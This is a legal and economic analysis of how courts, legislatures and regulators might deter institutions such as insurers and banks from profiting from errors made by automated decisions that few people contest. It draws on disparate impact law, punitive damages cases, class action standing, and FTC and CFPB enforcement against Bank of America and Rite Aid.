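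In a somewhat similar case in February 2026, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that a company whose software searched applicants' criminal records was not liable under the Fair Housing Act (Orrick's *Second Circuit finds no Fair Housing Act liability, reverses FCRA ruling* (2026)). The landlord had chosen which records would count against an applicant. A vendor may therefore escape liability if its customer sets the criteria, but the ruling offers little protection to a deployer that sets them.

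### Whether the appeal process can be the challenged practice

A plaintiff who wanted to challenge an appeal process would have to name a specific practice, such as a short deadline, an English-only form, or a policy of correcting errors only when somebody complains. Neither *Huskey* nor *SafeRent* is about an appeal process, but *Huskey* would support her challenge because the practice at issue there is also a way of handling claims.

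The insurer would answer that it offers everyone the same appeal and that patients cause the gap by not using it. This is a serious argument because *Inclusive Communities* requires the plaintiff to connect the disparity to the defendant's policy. But in *Griggs*, Duke Power was liable even though it had not created the unequal schooling that left fewer Black workers with diplomas. It had made a diploma a condition of promotion without showing that the jobs required one. An insurer that pays what it owes only after a complaint similarly makes complaining a condition of payment.

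The comparison is imperfect because many patients could file an appeal in an afternoon, while a worker could not get a diploma that quickly. The comparison is stronger if the patients who don't appeal are unaware that they can or are too ill to do so.

At the second step, the insurer could cite the cost of expert review and the need to close old files, which are both legitimate interests. Savings from uncorrected errors should not count in its favour, because it has no legitimate interest in keeping money it owes.

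The plaintiff could then propose a random audit as the less discriminatory alternative. In the example with two groups, suppose the insurer re-examines a random tenth of the refusals that nobody contested and corrects the errors it finds. On average, it would correct 14 more errors for group A and 19 more for group B. That would leave 132 and 172 errors uncorrected, a difference of 40 instead of 45. A small audit can therefore be used to measure the disparity, but it would barely reduce it.

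Reviewing every uncontested refusal would work much better. If the reviewers caught every error, the only errors left would be those that people contested and lost, six in group A and one in group B. For $10,000 claims, the review would cost far less than the errors it found, so a court could reasonably call it a workable alternative. For very small claims, the plaintiff would do better to propose a simpler appeal.

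The plaintiff may need an audit to show disparate impact. She needs to know how many wrong refusals each group received and how many of them the insurer corrected, and only the insurer has the files. Even the insurer may not record patients' race, so someone would have to survey them or estimate it.

### The law in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped supporting disparate impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to eliminate this kind of liability "to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so what remains depends on the area of law:

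| Area | Main federal law | What agencies have done | Private disparate impact claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Stopped investigating complaints based only on disparate impact | Available, because Congress wrote them into the law in 1991 |
| Housing, including some claims about home insurance | Fair Housing Act | Proposed to repeal HUD's rule | Available since the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling |
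| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Removed disparate impact from the main rule | Disputed, because the Supreme Court has never decided the question |
| Programmes that receive federal money | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Several departments repealed their rules | Unavailable since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling |

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, ended its disparate impact investigations in September 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). In January, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed leaving disparate impact in housing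 entirely to the courts. The repeal was still a proposal in August, when HUD also planned to remove the doctrine from its rules for recipients of federal money.

Lenders have seen the largest change. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its lending rule, effective July 21, 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Advocacy groups and companies had sued over the change by June (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing coalition also sued in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

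The CFPB argues that the credit statute lacks the language about effects that appears in the Fair Housing Act. The Justice Department's lawyers reached the same conclusion in a June 2026 opinion, which guides federal agencies but does not bind judges. In 2025 the Second Circuit upheld a disparate impact verdict against a mortgage lender under both statutes, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the lender's appeal.

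Title VI matters most for health insurers that take federal money, such as through Medicare Advantage. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs can't enforce agencies' disparate-impact rules under this law. Only the agencies can, and the Justice Department repealed its own rule in December 2025. Title VI would therefore be of little help to a Medicare Advantage patient who could show that racial groups contest errors at different rates but couldn't prove intent to discriminate.

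States have partly filled the gap. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association, reports that Illinois and New Jersey have preserved or strengthened disparate impact doctrine in lending, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in areas including housing, lending and health care (Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A deployer operating nationwide therefore still has reason to check for disparities.

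### The dispute over the doctrine

In its August proposal, HUD (2026) argues that disparate impact liability pushes organisations towards the discrimination that the Constitution forbids. An organisation may not know about a racial disparity until it investigates, so to protect itself it has to study outcomes by race, and it may then adjust its decisions to balance the outcomes. HUD also objects to the cost of compliance and to racial categories that it considers arbitrary.

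Defenders of disparate impact liability reply that the law does not require equal outcomes, because a defendant can justify a practice that produces a disparity. They also say that proof of intent is often unavailable. A model has no motives for a plaintiff to uncover, and the staff who bought it may never have considered race. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) presents disparate impact as a way to challenge algorithms with biased data or design.

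HUD's objection is strong against a lender or insurer that sets a different threshold for each race, but much weaker against reviewing every uncontested refusal or putting the appeal instructions on the front page. Those changes would help group B most because it has more uncorrected errors, but the insurer would apply them to everyone without needing to know anyone's race. It would need data on race only to measure the disparity, which HUD also regards as a burden. A rule requiring every insurer to review uncontested refusals would remove the need for that measurement.

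### People who are poor or ill

Many of the people least able to contest a decision do not belong to a protected group. Financial Services Perspectives lists the characteristics covered by the Fair Housing Act as race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, family status and disability. Income is not among them, so a tenant cannot bring a federal claim merely because a model makes more uncorrected errors about poor people.

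Whether an applicant has a legal claim can depend on where they live. In *SafeRent*, Massachusetts law protects people who receive housing assistance, so the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) covers one class of voucher holders regardless of race and another of Black and Hispanic voucher holders. In a state without such a law, a poor white applicant with the same score might have no claim.

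A similar gap affects some people who are ill. A patient with a serious long-term condition may count as disabled, but one who is exhausted for two months after an operation may not, even though she could miss an appeal deadline for the same reason.

Disparate impact law also offers no remedy when every group contests errors at the same low rate. Suppose group A's contest rate falls from 30% to 5%, matching group B's. Each group now has 191 uncorrected errors, and the insurer keeps $3.82 million instead of $3.37 million, but there is no longer a disparity on which to base a claim.

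## Setting penalties when few victims come forward

A court can also make uncontested errors unprofitable by requiring the deployer to pay more in the few cases it loses. The extra payment has to offset what the deployer gains from all the people who never object.

### Dividing the harm by the chance of paying

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974) treats lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time and money. His expected loss depends on both the size of the punishment and his chance of receiving it.

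*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) begins with the case where every offender pays. A factory, for example, can dump its waste or take it to a disposal site. If the fine for dumping equals the harm it causes, the factory will dump only when proper disposal would cost more than the harm.

The fine has to rise if some offenders escape. Suppose a wrong decision does harm *H*, the deployer ends up paying for it with probability *p*, and *D* is the amount it then pays. A wrong decision costs the deployer *p* · *D* on average. Setting this equal to the harm gives:

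*D* = *H* / *p*

Part of *D* is ordinary compensation, *H*, and the rest is punitive damages. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) concluded that deterrence ordinarily justifies punitive damages if and only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability.

If one in ten wronged patients appeals and nine in ten of those appeals succeed, the hypothetical insurer pays for 9% of its wrong refusals. Each $10,000 refusal it pays for should then cost it about $111,000. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs used an appeal rate of 0.2%, taken from HealthCare.gov plans. At that rate, the insurer would pay for only 0.18% of its wrong refusals, and the payment for each would be about $5.6 million.

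| Chance of paying (*p*) | Payment per successful case | Punitive damages as a multiple of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20,000 | 1 |
| 20% | $50,000 | 4 |
| 10% | $100,000 | 9 |
| 9% | $111,000 | 10 |
| 1% | $1 million | 99 |
| 0.18% | $5.6 million | 555 |

Of the 400 wronged patients, 9%, or 36, succeed. Together they receive $4 million, the amount the insurer owed all 400. If going without treatment caused each patient another $30,000 of harm, *H* would be $40,000 and each payment would rise to $444,000.

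These figures assume that every successful patient receives the multiplied sum. In practice, a patient who wins an appeal gets only her benefit and has to sue to get punitive damages. Suppose that 36 patients win appeals and one of the other 364 sues and wins. Her award would have to be $3.64 million for the insurer to pay $4 million in total.

### Single-digit ratios

US courts rarely allow awards on that scale. In 1981 Curtis Campbell caused a car crash in Utah that killed one man and permanently disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, could have settled both claims for $50,000, the limit of his policy. It went to trial instead, against the advice of one of its investigators, and assured Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe. The jury found him liable for $185,849. State Farm at first refused to pay the part above the policy limit, and its lawyer suggested that the couple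 put their property up for sale. State Farm later paid the full amount, but the Campbells sued it for bad faith and fraud.

The Campbells presented evidence that State Farm had a national scheme to meet its financial goals by capping what it paid on claims. The Utah Supreme Court approved $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It relied partly on testimony that State Farm acted so secretly that it would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. Taken literally, that probability would justify a total payment of $50 billion, which is the $1 million in compensation divided by the chance of punishment. By the same formula, the $146 million total would be right if State Farm had to pay in about one case in 146.

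The US Supreme Court rejected the punitive award by six votes to three in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). It held that the constitutional guarantee of due process requires punitive damages to be reasonably proportionate to the plaintiff's own harm, and that few awards above a single-digit ratio will qualify. If the compensation is substantial, the limit may be one to one. The Court said the argument that State Farm would rarely face punishment "had little to do with the actual harm sustained" by the Campbells.

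A ratio of nine to one would let a patient who lost $10,000 collect $100,000. That is enough to deter the insurer if at least 10% of wronged patients succeed. For every $10,000 it wrongly kept, the insurer would pay an average of $9,000 if 9% succeeded, but only $180 if 0.18% did.

The Court left some room for higher ratios where an especially bad act causes a small financial loss or where the injury is hard to detect. A wrongly refused $300 test might qualify, because the sum is small and the patient may not know that her policy covered it. The case for a higher ratio is weaker when she has lost $10,000.

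Six months later, in *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld a 37 to 1 ratio of punitive damages to compensation. According to Judge Richard Posner's opinion, a Chicago motel's exterminator offered to spray every room for $500 in 1998, but the motel refused. As bedbugs spread, the motel gave refunds to guests who complained, told desk clerks to call the insects "ticks" and kept renting out rooms that its own staff had marked as unfit. A brother and sister bitten in one of those rooms each won $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages.

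The motel acted much like a deployer that tolerates uncontested errors. The motel knew of the problem and paid the people who objected. Posner thought this may have cost less than closing for a thorough fumigation. He reasoned that if a wrongdoer is caught only half the time, a court should double the punishment when he is caught. This is the *H*/*p* formula with *p* at one half. The total of $191,000 per guest would match the formula if about one bitten guest in 38 sued and won. The jury probably chose the number another way, since it equals $1,000 for each of the motel's 191 rooms. Posner accepted that any exact figure would be arbitrary and said that judges should "police a range, not a point".

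He also considered whether anyone would bring such a case. A lawyer who takes a third of the winnings would earn about $3,300 from a $10,000 insurance claim, too little to justify taking on a company that fights hard. The same share of $111,000 would be $37,000.

Posner distinguished the Campbells' case because they had already received $1 million in compensation. A wrongly refused $10,000 claim is closer to the bedbug case, although judges outside the three states his court covers do not have to follow him. The ratio of punitive damages to compensation can also fall quickly as compensation grows. Horvitz & Levy's *Ventura County jury awards $1 million in punitive damages* (2025) reports another bedbug case in which two men won $1 million in compensation and another $1 million in punitive damages. Most people insured through a private employer cannot win punitive damages, because ERISA rules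 them out.

### Harm to people outside the case

A jury found that smoking had killed Jesse Williams, a heavy smoker in Oregon, and that the manufacturer of his cigarettes, Philip Morris, had knowingly misled him about the danger. His widow's lawyer had asked the jurors to think about how many other people in the state had been in Williams's position over 40 years. They awarded $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages.

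In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court voted five to four to set aside a judgment against Philip Morris, holding that a jury may not punish a company for injuring "strangers to the litigation". The company can't defend itself against their claims, for instance by showing that a particular smoker knew the risk. The jury would also have to guess how many victims there were and how badly they were hurt, and the Court found no precedent for such punishment. But a jury may still treat harm to others as evidence that the company's conduct towards the plaintiff was especially blameworthy. A commentary on the case, also titled *Philip Morris USA v. Williams*, calls this distinction "arguably contradictory", and it is hard to see how a juror could reliably apply it.

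The ruling could prevent courts from using the multiplier. A patient's lawyer could argue that $111,000 reflects only her own $10,000 loss and the insurer's 9% chance of having to pay for it. The insurer's lawyer could reply that $101,000 of the award represents other people's losses, which is arithmetically true. Posner's opinion predates the ruling, so it does not settle which description a court should accept.

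A random audit would partly address the Court's concern, because it would give the jury an estimate of how many patients the insurer wronged and how much they lost. But it would not give the insurer a chance to contest each patient's claim. A plaintiff faces less legal risk if she uses the audit to show that managers knew of the errors and kept the money, which is relevant to how blameworthy they were.

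### Class actions and TransUnion

A class action reduces the need for a multiplier by bringing many people's claims into one case. If one lawsuit covered all 364 patients whom the hypothetical insurer had not paid, and they won, the insurer would owe $3.64 million in ordinary compensation. But each class member needs standing to sue, and people who never noticed an error may struggle to show that they have it.

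In 2002 TransUnion, one of the three big US credit reporting agencies, began selling an extra service that checked people against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only names, not dates of birth. In 2005 Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944, sued because TransUnion had matched her with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. A jury awarded her $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages, and the judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. The jurors added a handwritten note urging the company to overhaul its practices.

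TransUnion then began requiring an exact match of first and last names and calling the result a "potential match", but it still did not compare dates of birth. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report linked him to the list. When he asked TransUnion for his file, it sent a copy without the alert and told him about the alert in a separate letter. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters within seven months. Divided among that many people, the $150,000 that Cortez won would come to about $18 each, so it is not surprising that her victory changed so little.

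The jury awarded each member of Ramirez's class $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. An appeals court cut the punitive damages to four times the statutory damages, which reduced the total to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The majority held that a person has standing to seek damages in federal court only if she suffered a "concrete" harm, even when a company has broken a law written to protect her. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 class members to other businesses during the seven months, which caused them a harm similar to defamation. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but no potential creditor had received it in that period, so they could not claim damages. At the appeals court's rate per person, the award would fall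 from about $40 million to $9.1 million.

Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the violation of a person's own legal right was historically enough to let her sue. The majority's rule also weakens deterrence, because TransUnion used the same careless method on all 8,185 people, and whether a report went out depended on who happened to apply for credit.

Ramirez's class also complained that TransUnion's letters made the errors harder to discover and correct. Only Ramirez had standing on that point. The majority found no evidence that anyone else had even opened the letters, or would have tried to correct their file after a clearer one. This is a serious obstacle for people who stay silent because they know too little, since people who noticed less also have less evidence that a confusing notice hurt them.

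A patient who paid a bill that her insurer owed has lost money, which counts as concrete harm. The standing requirement should therefore exclude fewer people from a class of wrongly refused patients. A patient whose hospital wrote off the bill would have more difficulty showing such harm. Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021) notes that the Court left open whether every member must show standing before a judge approves the class. If so, lawyers could need evidence about hundreds of patients before knowing whether they can represent them.

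The standing rule is less restrictive outside claims for damages. A risk of future harm can support a request for a court order to stop a practice if the risk is sufficiently imminent and substantial. Because the rule comes from the part of the US Constitution that governs federal courts, state courts may hear some cases that federal courts can't.

### Profits, fixed sums and fines

A court could order the insurer to surrender its gain instead of estimating each patient's loss. The insurer's profit from 400 wrong refusals is $3.62 million after the cost of handling appeals. Polinsky and Shavell mention a related reason for punitive damages: depriving people of gains they had no right to make. The calculation requires the insurer's accounts and an audit, but nobody has to establish how each patient suffered.

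Making the insurer surrender its profit still deters too little if it probably won't be caught. If it has a 10% chance of being ordered to hand over $3.62 million, it expects to lose $362,000 and keep the rest. The remedy also falls short when patients lose more than the insurer gains, as they do if going without treatment makes them sicker. It works best when discovery is nearly certain, or as a minimum to which a court adds compensation and a penalty.

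Legislators can also set a fixed sum in advance. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that Ramirez used, allows $100 to $1,000 for each person a company wilfully wrongs, without proof of how much the person lost. If a company wrongly refuses a $40 blood test and has a 9% chance of having to pay for it, *H*/*p* is $444, which is within that range, but for a $10,000 treatment even the $1,000 maximum would be far too low.

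Fixed sums can be too high in a class action, because they may have been set to make up for victims who don't sue, and a class action includes those victims. If all 400 patients who were refused a $40 test received $1,000 each, the insurer would pay $400,000 for $16,000 of harm. A legislator could avoid this by capping the total in a class action while still allowing the full sum for someone who sues alone.

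Public fines do not depend on patients coming forward if the regulator looks for errors itself. In their 2005 survey, Polinsky and Shavell explain that private lawsuits are suitable when the victim knows who harmed her, while public enforcement may be better when she cannot easily find out. A wrongly refused patient knows which insurer refused her but often doesn't know that the refusal was wrong, which is an equally good reason for a public body to investigate.

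Suppose a regulator examines the invented insurer once every four years and always detects its errors. If the regulator fined the insurer for only the latest year, the fine would have to be $16 million, four times that year's harm. If it instead counted the errors from all four years, *p* would be 1 and the fine would need no multiplier. The insurer would pay $16 million either way, but under the longer review the whole fine would correspond to errors in the files.

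Existing fines may be much too small. The most relevant civil penalty the Supreme Court found in the Campbells' case was $10,000 for an act of fraud. A single $10,000 fine for the invented insurer's whole practice would be trivial compared with its profit, but fining it that amount for each of the year's 400 wrong refusals would total $4 million. A legislature therefore has to decide whether each wrong refusal counts as a separate violation.

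### Estimating *p*

The multiplier depends on *p*, which is hard to know when most victims stay silent. A court that saw only the appeals could tell that the invented insurer had wrongly refused between 36 and nearly 1,000 patients. The correct payment per successful case could therefore range from $10,000 to almost $280,000.

An audit narrows the range. If a sample showed that 350 to 450 refusals were wrong, the payment would be about $97,000 to $125,000. If the insurer refused to hold an audit after losing a run of appeals, a court could reasonably resolve the uncertainty against it.

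A cruder approach, which saves work, is to use a standard multiplier for a whole class of cases. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, shows that once courts stop setting the multiplier case by case, dividing harm by probability generally no longer gives the best penalty. The best penalty may be lower or higher, depending on the rule courts use instead.

The multiplier can also change *p*. If news of a $111,000 award led half of the wronged patients to sue and win, the insurer would pay $22 million for $4 million of harm. A court would therefore have to recalculate the award as more people came forward, and stop multiplying once nearly everyone had.

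### Useful automation and innocent customers

A correctly set multiplier wouldn't make companies abandon models that do more good than harm, though companies may object that large penalties would. The invented insurer would pay $4 million for $4 million of harm. If its staff had made 500 errors where the model makes 400, replacing the model with staff would raise its expected bill by $1 million. The insurer also wouldn't have to check refusals of small claims, where the review costs more than the errors.

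The danger comes from penalties that exceed *H*/*p*. Calandrillo (2012) warns against enormous awards based only on moral outrage, but would allow punitive damages against a company that has escaped liability by luck, even if it did nothing especially wicked. In *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, Cooter (1999) applies the multiplier more narrowly, to intentional wrongdoing, and considers ordinary damages sufficient for unintended lapses.

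Cooter's limit is safer for automated decisions. Courts will sometimes mistake a correct refusal for a wrong one, and a tenfold penalty for honest errors would add to the pressure on deployers to pay doubtful claims. If the multiplier applies only to errors that a deployer knew about or deliberately avoided discovering, the deployer can avoid it by looking for its errors and paying what it owes.

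Polinsky and Shavell point out that punitive damages against a company often punish its shareholders and customers instead of the employees responsible. If the invented insurer passed a $4 million penalty on to its 20,000 members, each would pay $200. This is a good reason to doubt that the penalty gives the managers what they deserve. It is a weaker objection to deterrence, because an insurer that has to raise its prices to cover penalties will lose customers to competitors that don't.

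Very rare penalties have a different weakness. With *p* at 0.18%, 400 wrong refusals would lead to an average of 0.72 successful cases a year, each costing $5.6 million. A manager who expects to leave within two years might take that risk, and a small company might go bankrupt before paying in full. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. If they are right, a regulator should try to find more of the errors before it asks for larger penalties.

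### Who should receive the money

A patient who lost $10,000 and receives $111,000 gets a windfall, while 364 others get nothing. *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2003) presents this as a necessary consequence of the usual theories of punitive damages. Without some of the extra money, the patient might not find a lawyer. But deterrence depends on how much the insurer pays, regardless of who receives it.

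A legislature could therefore give the patient her loss, her legal costs and a reward for suing, and put the rest into a fund. Some US states already take a share of punitive awards. If 36 patients win $111,000 each, the amount above their own losses is about $3.64 million, which is what the insurer still owes the other 364. An administrator could use the insurer's files to find those patients and pay them. The insurer would pay the legal costs and rewards separately. *Philip Morris* makes this difficult, because the more openly a court sets the award to repay people outside the case, the more it looks like punishment for harming them. The arrangement would be easier to defend if the legislature created a separate duty to repay them.

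## Duties that apply whether or not anyone complains

A court can penalise an insurer only if somebody sues. A legislature can also require the insurer to check its refusals, and a regulator can enforce that duty even if no patient has complained or been harmed.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it causes, how likely it is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The invented insurer can afford the $4 million it owes, so its ability to pay matters little. Its high chance of escaping a lawsuit strongly favours regulation, because 364 of its 400 wronged patients get nothing. The other two points favour lawsuits. The insurer knows its model better than a regulator does, and courts spend money only on disputes people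 bring, while inspectors cost money even when every insurer is careful.

Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator without perfect information will write a rule that is too strict for some companies and too lenient for others, while the threat of a lawsuit is too weak because some companies escape liability. Suppose a rule requires expert review of every refused claim above $5,000. The reviewers would catch large errors that no patient contests. An insurer that knows its model also makes errors on $3,000 scans could ignore those errors without breaking the rule, but patients could still sue over them. If the rule requires an audit, the results also give the regulator some of the information it lacks.

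### The unfairness test

US consumer law contains a broad duty of this kind, a ban on unfair practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it against most businesses, and the CFPB enforces it against banks and other financial companies. A practice is unfair if:

1. it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers,
2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and
3. benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

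The agency does not have to prove that the company knew about its errors, broke a promise or harmed one group more than another.

A deployer will argue that people can avoid the injury by appealing. This argument is persuasive if an appeal takes one click and people know they will probably win. It is much weaker if an appeal would take a patient $300 worth of effort, she wrongly expects to lose, and only the insurer has seen the audit that would correct her expectation. Even if she wins, she has lost the time and waited for her treatment.

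Orkin, a pest control company, raised the yearly fee for about 207,000 customers whose contracts promised a fixed one, then reversed the increase for some who complained. The FTC found that these reversals did not make the injury avoidable, because only customers who complained got relief. A federal appeals court upheld the agency's decision in *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC* (1988).

### Bank of America's fraud filter

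During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 US states onto prepaid debit cards. If a cardholder reported an unauthorized transaction, federal law required the bank to investigate. Staff might check its location, review cash machine footage or contact the cardholder. Reports surged in the summer of 2020. Many were genuine, but according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, a significant number came from criminals.

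According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank began running the reports through an automated fraud filter on September 28, 2020. If a report matched any of three indicators, the bank rejected it without further investigation. Until March 2021 it generally froze the account as well, which cut the cardholder off from her remaining benefits. The bank had promised that cardholders would not have to pay for unauthorised transactions, so each wrong rejection presumably saved it a refund.

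The CFPB found that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would sometimes be wrong. In an internal presentation from September 2020, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". By June 2021 it had used the filter to wrongly reject about 188,000 reports. That figure leaves out correct rejections, so it doesn't show the filter's error rate.

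To unfreeze an account, Californians generally had to verify their identity with the state's unemployment agency. In July 2020 the agency had about 1,400 staff and received an average of 6.7 million calls a week. In August it resolved 1% of its calls. The bank made an exception only if a hardship complaint reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press. Cardholders had a way to recover their money, but the CFPB concluded that they could not reasonably avoid the injury. The bank had sent them to an overwhelmed agency and given them conflicting information about what to do.

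The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 Californian reports that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only for cardholders who asked it to reconsider. The CFPB called the reversals abusive, a separate violation that covers taking unreasonable advantage of people who cannot protect their own interests. The bank's behaviour closely resembles profiting when people don't complain, but the CFPB based its conclusion on the reversals themselves, not on the failure to correct them.

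Bank of America settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay $100 million to the CFPB and $125 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. The OCC (2022) had found that the bank broke the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The CFPB also prohibited the bank from rejecting reports or freezing these accounts solely because of an automated filter.

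The repayment terms are more relevant to people who stay silent. The bank had to work out whom it had wronged, refund them and add a lump sum for the time their accounts were frozen. People had to come forward only if they wanted compensation for larger losses, such as an eviction.

The law on electronic payments also limits what a bank can gain from delay. A bank has ten business days to investigate a reported error. It can take longer, up to 45 days in most cases, only if it first credits the customer's account provisionally. A patient who appeals an insurer's refusal usually gets no such credit, so she bears the cost of a slow review.

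### Rite Aid's face recognition

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The software compared customers with a database of tens of thousands of people and alerted staff to matches. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleges that thousands of these matches were false. For one person in the database, the software issued more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Staff who acted on false matches followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police, and in one case stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

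Rite Aid did not tell customers about the software and instructed staff not to reveal it, so customers were unlikely to work out what had gone wrong. According to the complaint, the company did not know the error rate. It had not tested the software's accuracy, even during a trial in a few stores, and between December 2019 and July 2020 staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. When Rite Aid changed vendors, it again asked for no evidence of accuracy, although it already knew about false matches.

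In the Rite Aid case, the FTC treated the company's failure to test its software and track the errors as part of the unfair practice. Under that approach, a company can't protect itself by staying ignorant, as it could if the penalty depended on what it knew. The case is only a partial example of profiting from uncontested errors, because Rite Aid probably gained little from turning away honest customers.

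Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars it from using face recognition in its stores for five years. It must assess the risks of any similar system in writing before using it and every year afterwards. The assessment must cover any tests of the system's error rate and whether those tests resemble conditions in the stores. The law firm Baker Botts notes that Rite Aid may not use a system without reliable scientific evidence of its accuracy. According to the FTC, the company must also notify customers when it acts against them because of a system's output.

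### Gaps in unfairness law

Federal law leaves most regulation of insurance to the states, so neither the FTC nor the CFPB could easily bring such a case against the invented insurer. State regulators would have to use their own laws on unfair claims handling, many of which prohibit insurers from routinely refusing claims without a reasonable investigation.

The agencies can also lose interest. The CFPB's *U.S. Bank National Association* describes a similar case from December 2023, in which U.S. Bank froze benefit cards without giving people an adequate way to prove their identity. The CFPB ended its order in September 2025, after the bank had made repayments and paid a $15 million penalty (CFPB, 2025). *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) reports that the OCC ended its Bank of America order in June 2026. Both banks may have fixed their problems, but any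 special duty to keep checking ends with the order that created it.

### Review without a request

The automatic outside review in Medicare Advantage protects patients who would otherwise give up after losing their first appeal. But it starts only after a patient appeals and the insurer upholds its refusal, which happened with about 2% of all prior authorization refusals in 2024.

Congress could require reviews of refusals even when no one contests them. At $300 per review, checking all 4.1 million refusals from 2024 would cost about $1.2 billion, while checking a random 1% would cost about $12 million. The smaller review would correct few errors directly, but it would be large enough to provide 400 files for each of 100 insurers, so the regulator could see which insurers most needed a full review.

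Reviewing cases one at a time can also miss a fault in the method. Lyons and colleagues suggest that an audit may be better at finding such faults, and note that Australia's Ombudsman can investigate problems that no individual case reveals. But an ombudsman depends on honest answers, and an official misled the Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of Robodebt.

### What insurers have to publish

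A 2024 CMS rule makes insurers publish their refusal and reversal rates. CMS hoped this would hold insurers accountable and help people choose a plan. But the rule requires only percentages, so insurers can leave out the number of appeals.

In July 2026, CMS told insurers that it expects them to include the numbers behind each percentage, according to KFF, but it still does not require them to. A rule that CMS proposed this year would require those numbers and a count of requests that remain refused after appeal. It would not require separate figures for each type of treatment, nor would it apply to the plans that many private employers fund themselves. Those plans cover most workers who get insurance through a job, and no public data exist for them.

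HHS OIG recommended that CMS go further and regularly collect a record of every request, including the type of service and any contractor involved. CMS has neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, which remains open. Such records would make it easier to spot a contractor whose refusals insurers nearly always reverse, and would give CMS a complete list of refusals from which to draw a random sample. CMS has begun a voluntary pilot that collects more detailed data. It intends to make such reporting mandatory from the 2027 plan year, but KFF expects the data to take several years to appear.

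Even complete counts would leave the error rate unknown. Publishing overturn rates could also make insurers that worry about their reputation less willing to admit errors, because an insurer that reverses its mistakes will look less accurate than one that rejects every appeal.

Disclosure can do more when a regulator acts on it. In 2025 Massachusetts made insurers submit detailed figures for each type of service. It then prohibited prior authorization for many services, including some that insurers almost always approved, such as physical therapy. Insurers can no longer wrongly refuse prior authorization for those services. The prohibition also removes a check on unnecessary treatment, but that check did little if insurers approved nearly every request.

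### How WISeR pays its reviewers

A public programme can also change how much its contractors earn from refusals. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, technology companies earn money from refusals but lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

In a simplified version, the company receives a share *s* of the price *V* of each treatment it refuses. With contest rate *c* and overturn rate *w* for wrong refusals, it earns on average from each one:

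*s* · *V* · (1 − *c* · *w*)

Suppose a company is paid 10% of the cost of each treatment it refuses, and a treatment costs $10,000. The company earns nothing if it approves the request, and would earn $1,000 from a wrong refusal if nobody could appeal. If one in ten wronged patients appeals, nine in ten of those appeals succeed, and the company returns the payment after each successful appeal, it still earns an average of $910 from a wrong refusal. Taking back the payment therefore removes only 9% of the reward.

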